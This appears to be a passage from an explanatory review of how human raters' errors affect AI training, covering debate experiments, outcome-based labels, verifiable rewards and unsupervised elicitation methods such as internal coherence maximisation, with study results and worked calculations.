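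In earlier experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that those advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. Real models are right more often, so a rater can do quite well by simply agreeing with them. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which human judges did better with debate, or any similar method, than when a modern model gave them its preferred answer and the reasons for it.

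They also re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Participants may have gained mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

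Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could ask GPT-3.5 questions, and it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

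| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the model | 55% |
| People after consulting it | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and consulting it | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The difference between 69% and 73% wasn't statistically significant. But on the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. It agrees with a 2024 study in which weaker language models, acting as judges, did better with debate when the stronger model was wrong but worse when it was right.

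In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually right but not always, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, which, much like a critique, indicate where the answer might be wrong. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, compared with 75% for GPT-4. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful, so better ones might have helped more.

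After doing research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was true even of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who checks those first may be reassured.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the model's answer helps, but going without it didn't hurt their accuracy much.

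This is a serious limit on fact-checking by raters. A web search can return support for a wrong answer, whereas a colour picker gives the same reading whatever the rater believes. Raters who compare two answers without knowing which one the model favours should be less exposed to this influence. But they still start from their own first impression, which is what misleads people in illusions and the Linda problem. The students who read two arguments about Linda were in effect judging a one-round debate, and most sided with the invalid argument.

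Debate and critiques are therefore better suited to blind spots than to errors that people find convincing. They also work only if the model can find the fault. Recchia and colleagues cite 2025 research by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could solve the same problem from scratch.

### Outcomes instead of opinions

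Sometimes developers can replace a rater's opinion with a record of what happened. A 2021 experiment on knee pain, by researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and other institutions, shows how much this can matter. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale might miss painful damage inside it. Training a model on radiologists' grades couldn't show which explanation is right, because the model would learn to miss whatever the radiologists miss.

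The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported in the knee. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, and tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The network also explained more of the differences by income and education:

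| Patients compared | Gap explained by radiologists' grade | Gap explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade within each racial group, so it had apparently detected something in the knee that the grading scale leaves out, rather than just recognising patients' race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. Training on a diverse group of patients helped it explain more of the racial gap in pain. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much on average.

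Pain reports are human judgements too, but the model's task was to predict the patient's own experience. The reports are also noisy, and the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Such noise tends to average out over 25,000 images, whereas a gap in the grading scale affects every image in the same way. The researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the network used. They estimated that using its score could raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%, but they didn't test whether those patients would benefit.

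Checking answers against outcomes could correct some of the errors discussed earlier. In the disease-test problem, follow-up records would show that only about 20 of every 1,000 people with a positive result were ill, whatever doctors had expected. Developers could also reward a forecast that came true or a repaired program that kept working.

The recorded outcome has to be the one that matters. If the knee network had predicted spending on treatment instead of pain, it would have underestimated illness in people who couldn't afford care. A user's thumbs-up at the end of a chat is just another opinion, and it may reward a comforting mistake. Many questions also have no later outcome to record, or the outcome takes years to arrive.

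### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward removes the rater from scoring. For a mathematics problem, the model writes several attempts, and a program compares each final answer with a stored one. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the disease-test problem 16 times, and gives the correct answer, 2%, twice and 95% fourteen times. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 2/16 = 0.125, so each correct attempt is 0.875 above average and each wrong one is 0.125 below. The correct answer earns full reward no matter how many people would have rejected it.

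The formula from the earlier derivation shows how much this matters. The correct answer now leads by 1 point, so training multiplies its odds by exp(1/λ). With raters, 75% of whom choose the wrong answer, training lowers its odds instead. If the model starts out correct 12.5% of the time, it ends up correct this often:

| Penalty strength λ | Verifiable reward | Raters, 75% of whom choose wrongly |
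|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 0.2% |

This works only if the model sometimes finds the correct answer. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of including a success. In the other batches, every attempt earns zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The check itself can contain human error. If the person who wrote the answer key wrongly believed that the answer was 95%, the program will reward 95% every time, with no dissenting minority of raters to soften the effect. The program may also be too literal and reject "1.96%" because the key has "2%". Tests for computer programs have a similar weakness because they cover only the failures that somebody thought of, as the programming experiment described earlier showed.

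Developers can reduce the risk by calculating the answer key instead of asking someone for it. A short program can play the Monty Hall game 100,000 times and count the wins, or read the grey values of squares A and B from the image file. The programmer still has to get the rules right. If the host opened a door at random and the program discarded the games where the car appeared, the simulation would show no advantage in switching.

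Formal proofs are the strictest check. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* by the mathematician Gil Kalai (November 2026) discusses an AI-generated disproof that OpenAI released that month. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed Lean, a proof checker that verifies every step, so its validity doesn't depend on what mathematicians expected. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean matches the original conjecture, because Lean can't detect a mismatch.

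Verifiable rewards can therefore remove raters' errors wherever someone can write a reliable check. However, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tasks have no such check. No program can tell whether an explanation is clear or advice is wise. A reward for the final answer can also leave bad reasoning uncorrected.

### Training with few or no human labels

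Some researchers try to use what a model has already learned in pretraining. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and others studied in 2023, a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for human raters, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. As discussed earlier, the stronger model may copy the weaker one's systematic mistakes. A related method, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains a model on simple questions that people answer reliably, in the hope that it will apply the same standard to harder ones.

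Wen and colleagues discard the human labels altogether. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), uses a base model to label a set of claims as true or false, and searches for labels that fit together. It scores each set of labels by

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To calculate mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. A contradiction occurs, for example, when two different answers to the same mathematics problem are both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

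There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. It resolves any contradictions, which may involve changing earlier labels.
4. It keeps the result if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount Δ, it keeps the result with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually shrinks.

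A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of surviving at the first step, but only about 21% after 1,000 steps. The early tolerance helps the search escape from bad starting labels. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. Accuracy on new examples was:

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
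| Judging answers to questions that attract misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers (Alpaca) | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the model did much better on that task than human raters could have taught it to. The Alpaca test, by contrast, used the majority vote of four people as the correct answer, so the 68.0% measures agreement with raters, including on any errors they shared.

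Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the comparison isn't independent evidence of which one was correct more often.

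The TruthfulQA result matters most for correct divergences, because it suggests that a base model can separate the truth from popular misconceptions without any human labels. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, shows that the test was flawed because its rule for contradictions drew on the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The rule required the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to share one label, because the key marks all of them false. A model that recognised London as obviously wrong would then automatically label the other three correctly.

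They also found that much simpler methods did nearly as well on the same tasks. Giving the base model a couple of examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. Apparently the examples helped mostly by showing the model what kind of question it faced. A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap. Increasing the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000 improved accuracy with correct labels by about another 10 points, but mostly didn't improve the methods without human labels.

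Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without correct labels to check against wouldn't know when to stop.

### When the coherent answer is wrong

Scoring labels by coherence favours those that follow a pattern the model can predict, and a shared human error can be such a pattern. A dataset might contain 100 variants of the disease-test problem, each with the popular answer and the correct one. Labelling every popular answer "true" and every correct one "false" involves no contradictions, and neither does the reverse, so the choice between the two labellings depends on mutual predictability.

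Suppose the model can predict a hidden label with 95% probability when the labels follow the popular rule, which takes one subtraction. When they follow Bayes' theorem, it sometimes slips in the calculation and manages only 80%. Counting one label per problem, the totals are

- popular answers: 100 × ln 0.95 ≈ −5
- correct answers: 100 × ln 0.80 ≈ −22

The popular answers score higher, so the algorithm would favour them. If the model were good enough at Bayes' theorem to reach 99%, the correct answers would score about −1 and the algorithm would favour those instead. The result depends on which pattern the model can apply most easily, and that pattern may not be truth. Wen and colleagues showed the reverse problem with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. This pattern was not prominent in the model, and ICM did no better than chance.

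In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how easily unsupervised elicitation methods pick up other patterns instead of the truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The note lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the damage seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

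The experiments tested a method that needs less computing power than ICM and labels data about as accurately, but they didn't test ICM itself. Training partly on easy questions with known answers, or combining many predictors, helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against.

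A few human labels can make ICM more accurate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes using ICM to predict how different groups of people answer survey questions. For the three groups on which it did worst, the researchers supplied the true answers to the four questions with the least confident labels, then ran the algorithm again. Accuracy improved substantially, and the largest gain was 33%, for Nigeria. Coherence fell, so the more coherent labels had been less accurate.

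On factual questions, a developer could supply measurements or proofs in the same way. But if the model has picked up a common misconception, it may give a wrong label with high confidence. The developer should therefore include some high-confidence labels in the checks, particularly on topics where people are known to make mistakes.
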